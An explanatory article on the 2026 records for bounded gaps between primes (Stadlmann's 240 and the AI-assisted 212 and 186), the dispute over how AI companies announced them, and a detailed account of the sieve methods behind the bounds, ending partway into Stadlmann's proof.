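# The prime gap record of September 2026: Stadlmann's proof, the AI companies' stronger bounds and the dispute that followed

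## What a bound on prime gaps says, and how the record fell in one week

A bound on prime gaps is a distance within which infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are proved to lie, and number theorists try to make it as small as they can. Yitang Zhang proved the first such bound, 70 million, in 2013. Others brought it down to 246 by 2014, and nobody improved on that for twelve years. On 31 August 2026, the number theorist Julia Stadlmann proved a bound of 240 in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (2026). On 3 September the start-up Axiom Math announced 212, and a few hours later OpenAI announced 186. Both companies had used AI systems in the work. Mathematicians then argued over credit, the timing of the announcements and what AI companies ought to do with open problems.

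### How mathematicians define the record

A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. The first few are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. A prime gap is the difference between two consecutive primes, meaning two primes with no other prime between them. The gap between 7 and 11, for example, is 4. All primes after 2 are odd, so every gap is even except the first, between 2 and 3.

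Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, the smallest even gap, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. Weijie Su, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the bound of 186, traced it to the French mathematician Polignac in an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*. In 1849, Polignac made the broader conjecture that every positive even number occurs infinitely often as a gap between consecutive primes. Zhang's theorem and its successors have not settled this for any specific even number.

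What they do settle concerns a quantity that number theorists write as $H_1$. If $p_n$ stands for the $n$th prime, then

$$H_1 = \liminf_{n\to\infty}\,(p_{n+1}-p_n).$$

$H_1$ is the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often. We can read the formula by considering the smallest gap among the primes beyond some point. As that point moves up, this smallest gap can only stay the same or grow, and $H_1$ is the value at which it settles. If it grew without bound, $H_1$ would be infinite, and before 2013 nobody could rule that out. The twin prime conjecture is the statement that $H_1 = 2$.

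A bound is a proved upper limit on $H_1$, so a smaller bound is a stronger theorem. Stadlmann proved that $H_1 \le 240$.

### What follows from a bound of 240, and what does not

The makers of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, keep a list of theorems to formalize. One entry, Lean's *Bounded gaps between primes*, states the older bound without using limits: for every number $n$, there are two primes greater than $n$ that differ by at most 246. Stadlmann's theorem is the same statement with 240 in place of 246. The two primes need not be consecutive, but the bound also holds for consecutive primes, since the next prime after the smaller one is at least as close.

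There are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes with a gap of at most 240. Except for the gap between 2 and 3, each of these gaps is one of the 120 even numbers from 2 to 240. If each size occurred only finitely many times, there would be only finitely many pairs, so at least one size must occur infinitely often. The theorem doesn't establish which. It might be 2, 240 or even all 120 sizes. OpenAI's bound of 186 cuts the list of candidates to 93 but doesn't establish which of them recurs.

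A bound of 240 means that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 240 apart, not necessarily exactly 240 apart. It doesn't show where the next close pair is or what share of all pairs are close. Most gaps between very large primes are far wider than 240, which is consistent with the theorem.

Some papers from the same autumn contain much larger figures for a related quantity, $H_2$, which measures the distance across three consecutive primes instead of two and is harder to control. For example, *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) proved $H_2 \le 31{,}140$, which is not directly comparable to Stadlmann's bound of 240 for two primes.

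### Average gaps

Near a large number $x$, the average gap between consecutive primes is about $\log x$, the natural logarithm of $x$. The average is roughly 7 near one thousand, 14 near one million and 2,300 near a number with a thousand digits. It passes 240 at numbers of around 105 digits and keeps growing without limit.

A bound on $H_1$ is informative because the average gap between primes grows as the numbers get larger. Gaps under 240 are ordinary among small numbers, but among numbers with a million digits the average gap is more than two million. The theorem guarantees that there are still pairs of primes within 240 of each other beyond any point one chooses.

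In 2005, Dan Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım proved that gaps smaller than any fixed fraction of the average, however small, occur infinitely often. The smallest fraction proved before then was about a quarter, by Helmut Maier in 1988, according to the website Theorem of the Day. But the average gap grows as numbers get larger, so any fixed fraction of it grows too. One hundredth of the average gap is 23 near a number with a thousand digits and about 2,300 near one with a hundred thousand digits. The 2005 theorem therefore left open whether $H_1$ was finite, although all later bounds use its method.

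### The largest gaps, and a second AI result

Gaps can also be as wide as one likes. If $N$ is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 100, then $N+2$ is divisible by 2, $N+3$ by 3, and so on up to $N+100$, which gives 99 numbers in a row without a prime. The same argument works with any number in place of 100. The open problem is how early such wide gaps appear. Number theorists write $G(X)$ for the largest gap between consecutive primes up to $X$ and look for lower bounds on it.

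AI systems moved this record too, in the same period. OpenAI's *Improved Long Gaps Between Primes* contains the history. Erik Westzynthius first proved that $G(X)$ outgrows the average gap, and Robert Rankin later found a sharper estimate. Paul Erdős offered 10,000 dollars for a proof that the constant in Rankin's estimate could be made arbitrarily large. James Maynard found one, and independently so did Kevin Ford, Ben Green, Sergei Konyagin and Terence Tao. The five then improved the estimate together. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol produced an argument that beat their joint result, a feat that the German magazine Spektrum reported as news in its own right. OpenAI's paper goes further still, with a proof it attributes to the newer model GPT-6 Astra and a complete version in Lean. For some constant $c>0$ and all sufficiently large $X$,

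$$G(X) \ge c\,\frac{\log X\,(\log_2 X)^2\,\log_4 X}{(\log_3 X)^2},$$

where $\log_2 X$ means the logarithm of the logarithm of $X$, and $\log_3$ and $\log_4$ continue the pattern. Apart from constants, this is larger than the five mathematicians' bound by a factor of $\log_2 X/\log_3 X$.

The two problems concern opposite extremes of the gaps between primes. A theorem about $G(X)$ guarantees a long stretch without primes somewhere below $X$, and the longer the guaranteed stretch, the stronger the theorem. A theorem about $H_1$ guarantees that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, and it is stronger when that distance is smaller. Progress on one problem does not improve the bound for the other. Press accounts could easily confuse them, because they share a vocabulary and several authors, and the same company published on both.

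### Why 186 is not most of the way to 2

More work or computing power alone is unlikely to bring the bound down to 2. The best bound in MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* is 6, even assuming the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, a strong unproved hypothesis about how evenly primes are spread. Discussing OpenAI's result, Su told 韩 that finer numerical work cannot lower the bound from 6 to 2 because sieve theory, the method behind every bound so far, has a structural limit there. Su also thought that, without the conjecture, even a single-digit bound would require an essential improvement in the method.

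### The record from 2013 to September 2026

The three new bounds come from Stadlmann's paper, Axiom Math's *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes* (by Charton, Hong and colleagues) and OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*. The last column of the table gives the number of even gap sizes that remain candidates for recurring forever.

| Bound on $H_1$ | Who proved it | Date | Candidate gap sizes |
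|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Yitang Zhang | May 2013 | about 35 million |
| 4,680 | Polymath8, first phase | 2013 | 2,340 |
| 600 | James Maynard | 2013 | 300 |
| 246 | Polymath8, second phase | 2014 | 123 |
| 240 | Stadlmann | 31 August 2026 | 120 |
| 212 | Axiom Math (Charton and colleagues) | 3 September 2026 | 106 |
| 186 | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 93 |

The size of a step in this table is a poor guide to its difficulty. Zhang's bound is by far the weakest, but his theorem is by far the most important because it gave the first finite bound. He was then a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who taught calculus to undergraduates. According to the university's *UNH Mathematician's Proof Is Breakthrough Toward Centuries-Old Problem* (2013), he presented the proof at Harvard on 13 May 2013, and the *Annals of Mathematics* had already accepted the paper. Polymath8, an open online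 collaboration, then refined his argument. A few months after Zhang's announcement, Maynard found a different approach that gave a bound of 600, and a second phase of Polymath8 lowered that to 246.

The step from 246 to 240 also looks tiny because the method can produce only certain values, and 240 is the next one below 246. Stadlmann presented the result as a "proof of concept" and wrote that limited time and resources had kept her from pushing further. Axiom Math, by contrast, reached 212 by applying a large amount of computing to her method.

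OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August, one day before Stadlmann's, but the company released it on 3 September. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), a Chinese news report from the following day, says that Axiom made its announcement in the morning and OpenAI followed a few hours later. MathWorld notes that such dates identify documents and do not establish who was first. Its list for that week also includes a second proof of 240, by Hanxin Zhang, and a bound of 236 by Shiva Kintali, both with AI assistance.

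### The people and the companies

Stadlmann is J.L. Doob Research Assistant Professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to her current profile there, which lists courses she has taught since autumn 2024. But 新智元 calls her an Oxford mathematician, and the Chinese text of Su's interview places her at Illinois State University, a different institution. The Oxford label comes from her doctorate there under Maynard, and the University of Oxford's *Julia Stadlmann* page still describes her as a fourth-year doctoral student. She spent a year at Stanford between Oxford and Illinois. An earlier paper of hers on prime gaps had improved the bounds for $H_2$ to $H_5$. The work that led to 240 took about two years, according to the Polish press report *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (Kowal, 2026).

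Axiom Math is a start-up that builds AI for mathematical research. Its main system, AxiomProver, writes proofs in Lean. The company was already familiar with prime gaps because it had recently used AxiomProver to put the proof of the older bound of 246 into Lean. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and Charton, describes that project.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a general AI company that uses mathematics as one of many tests of its models. Its paper on short gaps names no human author and credits the proof to GPT-6 Astra. Su, who is also a professor of statistics at the University of Pennsylvania, told 韩 that he had wanted to try an internal version of the model on a problem he had known since primary school, and described his part as auxiliary.

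Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, is involved in both the mathematics and the dispute. He and Maynard independently developed the approach behind the bound of 600 at about the same time, and Tao helped lead Polymath8. He holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. On 11 September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), he published a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists, including himself, against the way AI companies use mathematical problems as benchmarks.

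### What the dispute was about

Mathematicians argued more about how the companies had behaved than about the theorems. By 22 August a rumour was circulating that an AI company had a much lower bound and was holding it back to get the most publicity; a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated the rumour with distaste. According to Kowal, Stadlmann published when she did partly because she had heard about OpenAI's work. Three days later Axiom Math had used her ideas to lower the bound to 212, close to what mathematicians thought she could have reached herself with more time and computing power. Axiom's paper credits her with the analytic ideas, but that does not give her back the chance to develop her own method. Tao called the week an "unedifying spectacle", according to theHigherGeometer. The argument soon widened to the supply of good open problems, the training of young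 mathematicians and the rules companies should follow when they work on problems that other people are already trying to solve.

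## How sieve theory proves that close primes never run out

Every bound on $H_1$ so far has been proved by the same method. Number theorists fix a pattern of whole numbers, slide it along the number line and prove that it contains at least two primes at infinitely many positions. Two primes inside the pattern are no further apart than its ends, so the width of the pattern is a bound on $H_1$. A narrower pattern gives a better bound, but it has fewer members, which makes it harder to prove that two of them are prime.

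### Admissible tuples

Adding $n$ to each number in the pattern {0, 2, 6} gives $n$, $n+2$ and $n+6$, which are all prime when $n$ is 5, 11, 17 or 41, for example. The pattern {0, 2, 4} gives three primes only once, at 3, 5 and 7. Its members leave remainders of 0, 2 and 1 when divided by 3, which are all the possible remainders, so one of $n$, $n+2$ and $n+4$ is always a multiple of 3. The only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself.

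A set of $k$ whole numbers is an admissible $k$-tuple if, for every prime $p$, its members miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by $p$. The set {0, 2, 6} is admissible. Its members are all even, so they miss remainder 1 on division by 2. On division by 3 they leave 0, 2 and 0, so they miss remainder 1 again. Any larger prime has at least five possible remainders, and three numbers cannot cover them all. For the same reason, only the primes up to $k$ need checking for a set of $k$ numbers.

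Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that every admissible tuple has infinitely many shifts in which all members are prime. Since {0, 2} is admissible, their conjecture includes the twin prime conjecture. Nobody had proved any case with more than one member when Maynard (2013) introduced the weights behind the bound of 600 in *Small gaps between primes*. Number theorists can prove a weaker statement, called DHL[$k$,2] after Dickson, Hardy and Littlewood, which says that every admissible $k$-tuple has infinitely many shifts that contain at least two primes.

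A proof of DHL[3,2] would apply to {0, 2, 6} and give $H_1 \le 6$. A proof of DHL[50,2] applies to every admissible 50-tuple, so we can choose the shortest, whose width, or diameter, is 246. *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (Polymath, 2014) gives an example that begins 0, 4, 6, 16, 30 and ends 240, 244, 246. The shortest admissible 49-tuple has diameter 240, so the method gives no bound between 240 and 246.

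One can therefore lower a bound either by reducing $k$ or by finding a narrower tuple of the same size. According to the Polymath8 project's page of records, contributors cut Zhang's 70 million to about 57.6 million in late May 2013 by finding a narrower tuple with 3,500,000 members, without changing his number theory. Mathematicians know the minimum diameter for every $k$ up to 342, so narrower tuples cannot improve the bound for those sizes. Since then, progress on $H_1$ has come from reducing $k$.

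### The averaging argument

To prove DHL[$k$,2], Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım gave each $n$ a non-negative weight and took the weighted average of the number of primes in the shifted tuple. If the average is more than 1, some shift contains at least two primes.

Here is an invented example with five shifts of a 3-tuple.

| Shift | Primes in it | Weight | Weight × primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
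| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 3 | 10 | 11 |

The plain average is 3/5, or 0.6, which doesn't show that any shift contains two primes. The weighted average is 11/10, or 1.1, which is greater than 1, so some shift must contain at least two primes. We can conclude this from the totals 10 and 11 alone, but we need the rows to identify the shift as E.

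In a real proof nobody knows the rows, but one can still work out the totals. Suppose C has its prime in first position and E has its primes in first and third position. The shifts with a prime in first position have a total weight of 3 + 4 = 7. The total is 0 for the second position and 4 for the third, so the three totals again add up to 11. Each total requires checking for a prime in only one position. Sums over shifts with primes in two chosen positions would be more direct, but Polymath noted that estimating them is at least as hard as proving the twin prime conjecture.

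In symbols, one looks at all $n$ between a large number $x$ and $2x$ and tries to prove that

$$\sum_{x\le n\le 2x} w_n\,\bigl(\text{number of primes among } n+h_1,\dots,n+h_k \;-\; 1\bigr) > 0,$$

where $w_n$ is the weight of $n$ and $h_1,\dots,h_k$ are the members of the tuple. If this holds for every large $x$, there are infinitely many shifts with two primes.

### Weights built from divisors

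Equal weights don't work because primes are too rare. Among numbers with a thousand digits, about one in 2,300 is prime, so a shifted 50-tuple contains about 0.02 primes on average, and the average falls further as the numbers grow. The weights therefore have to favour shifts that are likely to contain primes. The ideal weight would be 1 if all members of the shifted tuple are prime and 0 otherwise, but nobody can compute the totals for such weights.

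The usual compromise goes back to the mathematician Atle Selberg. It replaces the question of whether a number is prime with a sum over its small divisors. The Möbius function $\mu(d)$ supplies the signs: it is $+1$ if $d$ is a product of an even number of different primes (or is 1), $-1$ if that number is odd, and 0 if the square of a prime divides $d$. For a single number $m$, one possible weight is

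$$\Bigl(\sum_{d\mid m,\; d\le R}\mu(d)\Bigl(1-\frac{\log d}{\log R}\Bigr)\Bigr)^2,$$

where $R$ is the size of the largest divisor used. Take $R=10$. The only divisor of 101 in range is 1, so its weight is 1. For 102, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 contribute $1-0.699-0.523+0.222$, which is 0. The weight of 105, which is 3 × 5 × 7, is about 0.0004. Numbers with several small prime factors get little weight because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. But 121, which is 11 × 11, gets the same weight as the prime 101. The weight picks out numbers without small factors, and not all of them are prime.

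Squaring the sum ensures that no weight is negative. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım applied a weight of this kind to the product $(n+h_1)\cdots(n+h_k)$ and replaced $1-\log d/\log R$ with a more carefully chosen function of $d$.

### Why the method meets a limit at the square root

Squaring a sum over divisors gives one term for every pair of divisors $d$ and $e$. For each pair, one must count the $n$ that satisfy both divisibility conditions, and then count how many of those make a given member of the tuple prime. Together, the two conditions fix the remainder when $n$ is divided by a modulus $q$, which can be as large as $d$ times $e$. If the divisors go up to $x^{1/4}$, the moduli go up to $x^{1/2}$. For example, when $x$ has about 100 digits, divisors of 25 digits lead to moduli of 50 digits.

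Counting the whole numbers that leave a given remainder when divided by a modulus $q$ is easy, since they occur at every $q$th place. Primes are less regular, but all primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and about a quarter of them have each ending. The proof needs the same kind of evenness for moduli that grow with $x$. This is harder to establish for a large modulus because there are more possible remainders and fewer primes for each.

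The primes have level of distribution $\theta$ if, for every $A>0$,

$$\sum_{q\le x^\theta}\ \max_{a}\ \Bigl|\pi(x;q,a)-\frac{\pi(x)}{\varphi(q)}\Bigr| \;\le\; C_A\,\frac{x}{(\log x)^A}.$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $\pi(x;q,a)$ is the number of those that leave remainder $a$ on division by $q$. The maximum is taken over the remainders that share no factor with $q$, and $\varphi(q)$ is the number of these remainders. The constant $C_A$ depends only on $A$. The expression between the bars is the error for one remainder. The condition allows large errors for a few moduli as long as the total stays small.

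The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, from the 1960s, establishes this for every $\theta$ below 1/2. Peter Elliott and Heini Halberstam conjectured that it holds for every $\theta$ below 1. John Friedlander and Andrew Granville later showed that the conjectured range essentially cannot be extended.

Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım therefore narrowly missed proving bounded gaps. *The work of James Maynard* (2022), a survey, explains that their weights barely fail with divisors up to $x^{1/4-\varepsilon}$, for any small positive $\varepsilon$, and would have succeeded with divisors up to $x^{1/4+\delta}$, for any positive $\delta$.

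### Zhang's way past one half

Zhang got past 1/2 by restricting the moduli to smooth numbers, which have only small prime factors. He proved an estimate for these moduli and showed that it was enough for a modified version of the argument. Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz had already observed that a weaker estimate like this would be enough.

Smooth numbers help because one can split them into factors of almost any chosen size, and proofs of such estimates depend on splitting the modulus. For example, 30,030 is the product of the primes from 2 to 13. It splits into two nearly equal factors, 165 and 182, while 30,029 is prime and cannot be split.

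Zhang's moduli went up to about $x^{1/2+1/584}$, an exponent of roughly 0.5017. Because this was so little above 1/2, he needed a tuple of 3,500,000 members, which led to his bound of 70 million. The first phase of Polymath8 raised the exponent further and used the gain more efficiently. By late July 2013 the project's page listed a provisional $k$ of 632, which led to the bound of 4,680.

### The Maynard–Tao weights

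Maynard and Tao changed the weights instead. The older weights depend on a single divisor $d$ of the whole product $(n+h_1)\cdots(n+h_k)$. In the new ones each member of the tuple has a divisor of its own:

$$w_n=\Bigl(\sum_{d_1\mid n+h_1,\;\dots,\;d_k\mid n+h_k}\lambda_{d_1,\dots,d_k}\Bigr)^2.$$

The coefficients $\lambda$ combine Möbius signs with a smooth function of the sizes of all $k$ divisors. The product $d_1\cdots d_k$ must still be below $R$, so the moduli are no larger than before.

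To choose the coefficients, one measures each divisor on a logarithmic scale, $t_i=\log d_i/\log R$. The limit on the product becomes $t_1+\cdots+t_k\le 1$. This region of allowed sizes is the support. The weights come from a function $F(t_1,\dots,t_k)$ that is zero outside the support, and two kinds of integral then determine the totals:

$$I(F)=\int F^2\,dt_1\cdots dt_k,\qquad J_i(F)=\int\Bigl(\int F\,dt_i\Bigr)^2 dt_1\cdots dt_{i-1}\,dt_{i+1}\cdots dt_k.$$

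$I(F)$ corresponds to the total weight, and $J_i(F)$ to the weight of those $n$ for which $n+h_i$ is prime. Write $M_k$ for the largest value that the ratio $(J_1+\cdots+J_k)/I$ can approach. Maynard proved that the weighted average number of primes can come as close as one likes to $\tfrac{\theta}{2}M_k$. It has to exceed 1, so the test is

$$M_k>\frac{2}{\theta}.$$

The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows any $\theta$ below 1/2, so the question about primes reduces to finding a function of $k$ variables for which the ratio exceeds 4.

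The ratio depends on the choice of $F$. If $F$ equals 1 everywhere on the support, the ratio is $2k/(k+1)$, which is 1.5 for three members and 1.96 for fifty, and never reaches 2. Polymath pointed out that if $F$ depends only on the sum $t_1+\cdots+t_k$, the ratio cannot exceed 4. Such functions correspond to the weights of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, which is why their method fell just short of proving bounded gaps. When $F$ can depend on each $t_i$ separately, the best ratio grows without limit, roughly like $\log k$.

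This is why Maynard did not need Zhang's estimates. For any positive level of distribution $\theta$, $M_k$ exceeds $2/\theta$ once the tuple is large enough. *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014), an exposition, calls the old barrier at 1/2 "somewhat illusory". Maynard found an explicit function with a ratio above 4 for $k=105$. Since there is an admissible 105-tuple of diameter 600, he obtained $H_1\le 600$ from the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem alone.

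Some papers give the threshold as 1 instead of 4 because they measure divisors against $x$ instead of $R$, so the support becomes $t_1+\cdots+t_k\le 1/4$. Each $J_i$ contains one more integration than $I$, so shrinking all lengths by a factor of four also divides the ratio by four, and the test stays the same. Charton and colleagues use both scales in their proof of 212.

### How Polymath8b reached 246

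Polymath8b, the second phase of Polymath8, first computed better functions on the same support. For $k=54$ it found a ratio above 4.00238, which gives a bound of 270. The plain support could not have led to 246, because Polymath proved that $M_k$ is at most $\frac{k}{k-1}\log k$, which is about 3.99 for $k=50$, below the 4 required.

So the project enlarged the support to $t_1+\cdots+t_k\le 1+\varepsilon$, with a small positive $\varepsilon$. Some pairs of divisors then produce moduli beyond $x^{1/2}$, where the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem no longer applies. To avoid them, consider the sum for a prime in position $i$. The number $n+h_i$ is then prime and has no divisor in range except 1, so only the other $k-1$ divisors matter. Split the sum inside the square into a part $a$, in which the sizes of these other divisors add up to at most $1-\varepsilon$, and a part $b$ with the larger ones.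 Then

$$(a+b)^2=a^2+2ab+b^2\ \ge\ a^2+2ab.$$

The terms in $ab$ have a combined size of at most $(1-\varepsilon)+(1+\varepsilon)=2$ on the scale of $R$, where 2 corresponds to $x^{1/2}$. Only $b^2$ leads to larger moduli. Since a square is never negative, leaving out $b^2$ still gives a valid lower bound for the number of primes. Computing the total weight requires counting whole numbers, not primes, so the larger moduli cause no problem there.

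Leaving out $b^2$ loses some of the primes, because the integrals $J_i$ now cover only the smaller region $1-\varepsilon$, but slightly enlarging the support still helps overall. With $\varepsilon=1/25$ and $k=50$, Polymath8b found a polynomial with a ratio above 4.0043. The weighted average is therefore about 1.001 primes per shift, and anything above 1 is enough. In their blueprint for Axiom Math's Lean proof, Chen, Hariharan and colleagues derive 600 and 246 from a single argument, with $\varepsilon=0$ for the first and $\varepsilon=1/25$ for the second. They assume only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem.

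### Why 246 stood for twelve years

One obstacle was computation. The case $k=50$ had taken two weeks of computing and only just succeeded. Polymath thought that a more efficient choice of functions might make $k=49$ feasible. But according to the retrospective *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), further progress seemed to need enormous amounts of computation, and the participants were happy to "declare victory".

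The other obstacle was that the two main advances of 2013 did not combine well. Zhang's estimates give a level above 1/2, which lowers the threshold in Maynard's method. But they apply only to smooth moduli, and the simplest way to guarantee those is to keep each divisor $d_i$ small, which cuts away much of the support.

In Polymath's version, raising the level of distribution from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the threshold only from 4 to about 3.92, but no $t_i$ may then exceed about 0.087, where previously a single $t_i$ could be as large as 1. This exchange was still worthwhile for $H_2$, the distance across three consecutive primes, because Polymath needed tuples of 35,410 members, and when so many members share a total of 1, most $t_i$ are tiny anyway. For $H_1$, as Stadlmann notes, the losses outweighed the gains, so the proof of the 246 record used no estimate newer than the 1960s.

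The likely gain also looked small. The survey *Gaps between primes* (2019) judged that the newer estimates would probably bring only small improvements to 246. That was too pessimistic, since the bound of 212 depends on them. Polymath had already suggested supports with more complicated shapes, but could not evaluate the integrals quickly and accurately in around 50 dimensions. Stadlmann's support has a shape of this kind, allowing larger moduli only if they have a large smooth part.

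### What stronger assumptions would give

If the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true, $\theta$ can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the threshold $2/\theta$ falls from 4 to just over 2. Maynard showed that $M_5$ exceeds 2, and {0, 2, 6, 8, 12} is an admissible 5-tuple, so the conjecture implies $H_1\le 12$. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had obtained a bound of 16 from the same assumption.

The generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture predicts the same evenness for primes and for a wide class of sequences built by multiplying numbers from two ranges. It allows a larger support. Polymath8b first used it to reach a bound of 8, with a 4-tuple, and then 6, with a 3-tuple. To reach 6, the project needed a ratio above 2. It divided a three-dimensional region into 60 pieces, chose a polynomial for each, and obtained about 2.00000006.

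| Assumption | Ratio must exceed | Tuple size $k$ | Bound on $H_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain support (Maynard) | 4 | 105 | 600 |
| None, plain support (Polymath8b) | 4 | 54 | 270 |
| None, enlarged support (Polymath8b) | 4 | 50 | 246 |
| Elliott–Halberstam | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Generalized Elliott–Halberstam | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Polymath also showed that if the generalized conjecture is true, then either there are infinitely many twin primes or every sufficiently large even number lies within 2 of a sum of two primes. The second possibility is nearly Goldbach's conjecture. The argument does not show which of the two holds.

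### The parity problem

No assumption of this kind lowers the bound from 6 to 2. The obstacle is the parity problem, which Selberg identified. A number's parity here is whether it has an odd or even number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one, so its parity is odd. The toy weight above gave the same value to 101, which has odd parity, and 121, which has even parity.

A number's parity here means whether it has an even or odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The whole numbers $n$ fall into two groups, according to whether $n$ and $n+2$ have the same parity or opposite parities. Every pair of twin primes belongs to the first group, because both primes have odd parity. Number theorists expect parity to behave like a coin toss, independent of remainders. If so, each group contains about half of all $n$, and the two groups look alike in every count that a sieve uses. A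 sieve proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many twin primes, would then work equally well for the second group, which contains none, so no such proof can exist.

The same reasoning rules out a sieve proof of a bound of 4. Suppose we keep only those $n$ for which the middle number in the pattern $n$, $n+2$, $n+6$ has the opposite parity to both others. About a quarter of all $n$ should remain, and the sieve counts should look the same as before, yet no two primes in the pattern can now be 2 or 4 apart. This argument cannot rule out a bound of 6, because that would require three numbers of which no two share a parity, and there are only two parities.

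Polymath describes this argument as heuristic, because it assumes without proof that parity behaves randomly. The argument also applies only to proofs that rely on how sequences are distributed among remainders. Friedlander and Iwaniec got around the parity problem when they proved that there are infinitely many primes of the form $a^2+b^4$, using another kind of estimate that involves products of two variables. Polymath knew of no plausible way to obtain such an estimate for twin primes.

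### Does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis change this?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checkers accepted it, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge proved a generalization to a family of related functions.

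The proof does not change any of the bounds on $H_1$. The original Riemann hypothesis concerns how many primes there are up to $x$, while the sieve depends on how they are distributed among remainders. The generalized Riemann hypothesis covers the functions that describe primes with a given remainder, but even the full hypothesis adds nothing to what is already available to the sieve.

For a single modulus, the generalized Riemann hypothesis limits the error in the count of primes to about $\sqrt{x}$, apart from logarithms. The sieve adds these errors over all moduli up to $x^\theta$, for a total of about $x^{\theta+1/2}$. This total stays below $x$ only if $\theta$ is less than 1/2, the same range that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers. The theorem limits the errors only on average over the moduli, which is enough for the sieve.

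In 1926 Hardy and Littlewood assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis and showed that gaps of at most about two thirds of the average occur infinitely often. *Gaps between primes* (Liu, 2025) recounts that in 1965 Enrico Bombieri and Harold Davenport replaced that assumption with the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and lowered the fraction to one half.

A bound of 12 would need the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which no known argument derives from the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In *Pair correlation of zeros of Dirichlet L-functions*, Kandhil, Languasco and Moree (2024) assume the generalized hypothesis and look for a way to prove Elliott–Halberstam using finer information about how the zeros are spaced.

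The Riemann hypothesis matters for the largest gaps. In 1936 Harald Cramér proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the gap after a prime $p$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{p}\,\log p$. This bound is now an unconditional theorem. For a prime with a thousand digits, the bound has about 500 digits.

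## Stadlmann's proof of the bound 240

Stadlmann's bound of 240 follows from DHL[49,2], which improves on the DHL[50,2] that Polymath8b had proved. Until then, using the estimates beyond level 1/2 had lost more than it gained for $H_1$, because they hold only for moduli with special factorizations. Stadlmann reduced this loss by changing the support of the sieve weights. She proved that the primes are spread evenly enough for the moduli the new support produces, and then carried out the ratio test in 49 variables.

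### Her earlier estimate for smooth moduli

Stadlmann's proof depends on a theorem from her time at Oxford. In *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes* (2023), she proved that the primes have a level of distribution of 1/2 + 1/40, or 0.525, for smooth moduli. Polymath had reached 1/2 + 7/300, or about 0.523. *Advances in Mathematics* published her paper in 2025.

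Proofs of such estimates turn the error in the prime count into exponential sums, which are sums of complex numbers of length 1. If these numbers point in many different directions, they largely cancel, and the error is small. One tool for proving this cancellation is the q-van der Corput process, which relies on a factorization of the modulus. We shift the variable of the sum by multiples of one factor. The part of each term that depends on this factor stays the same, so comparing the shifted sums reduces the problem to a smaller modulus. Stadlmann modified the process to use an additional average in some of Polymath's sums.

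Her theorem improved the bounds for longer runs of primes. Let $H_m$ be the smallest distance spanned by infinitely many runs of $m+1$ consecutive primes. Polymath had proved that $H_m$ grows no faster than about $e^{3.822m}$. Roger Baker and Alastair Irving lowered the constant in the exponent to 3.815, and Stadlmann lowered it to 3.8075. But her theorem did not improve the bound on $H_1$, because the restriction to smooth moduli still weakened the argument too much in that case.

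In her new paper, Stadlmann measures divisors against $x$, so the plain support is $t_1+\cdots+t_k\le 1/4$ and the ratio must exceed 1. On this scale, Polymath's limit on each coordinate at level 0.51 is about 0.022.

### Joining two supports

Stadlmann's idea was to keep the region that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows and add a thin band around it. The inner region is

$$S_{BV}:\quad t_1+\cdots+t_k\le \tfrac14,$$

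and the outer band is

$$S_Z:\quad \tfrac14\le t_1+\cdots+t_k\le \tfrac14+\omega\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t_i>\delta}t_i\le b.$$

Here $\omega$ and $\delta$ are small positive numbers. A coordinate is large if it exceeds $\delta$ and small otherwise. In the band, the large coordinates may add up to at most $b$, which can depend on how many of them there are.

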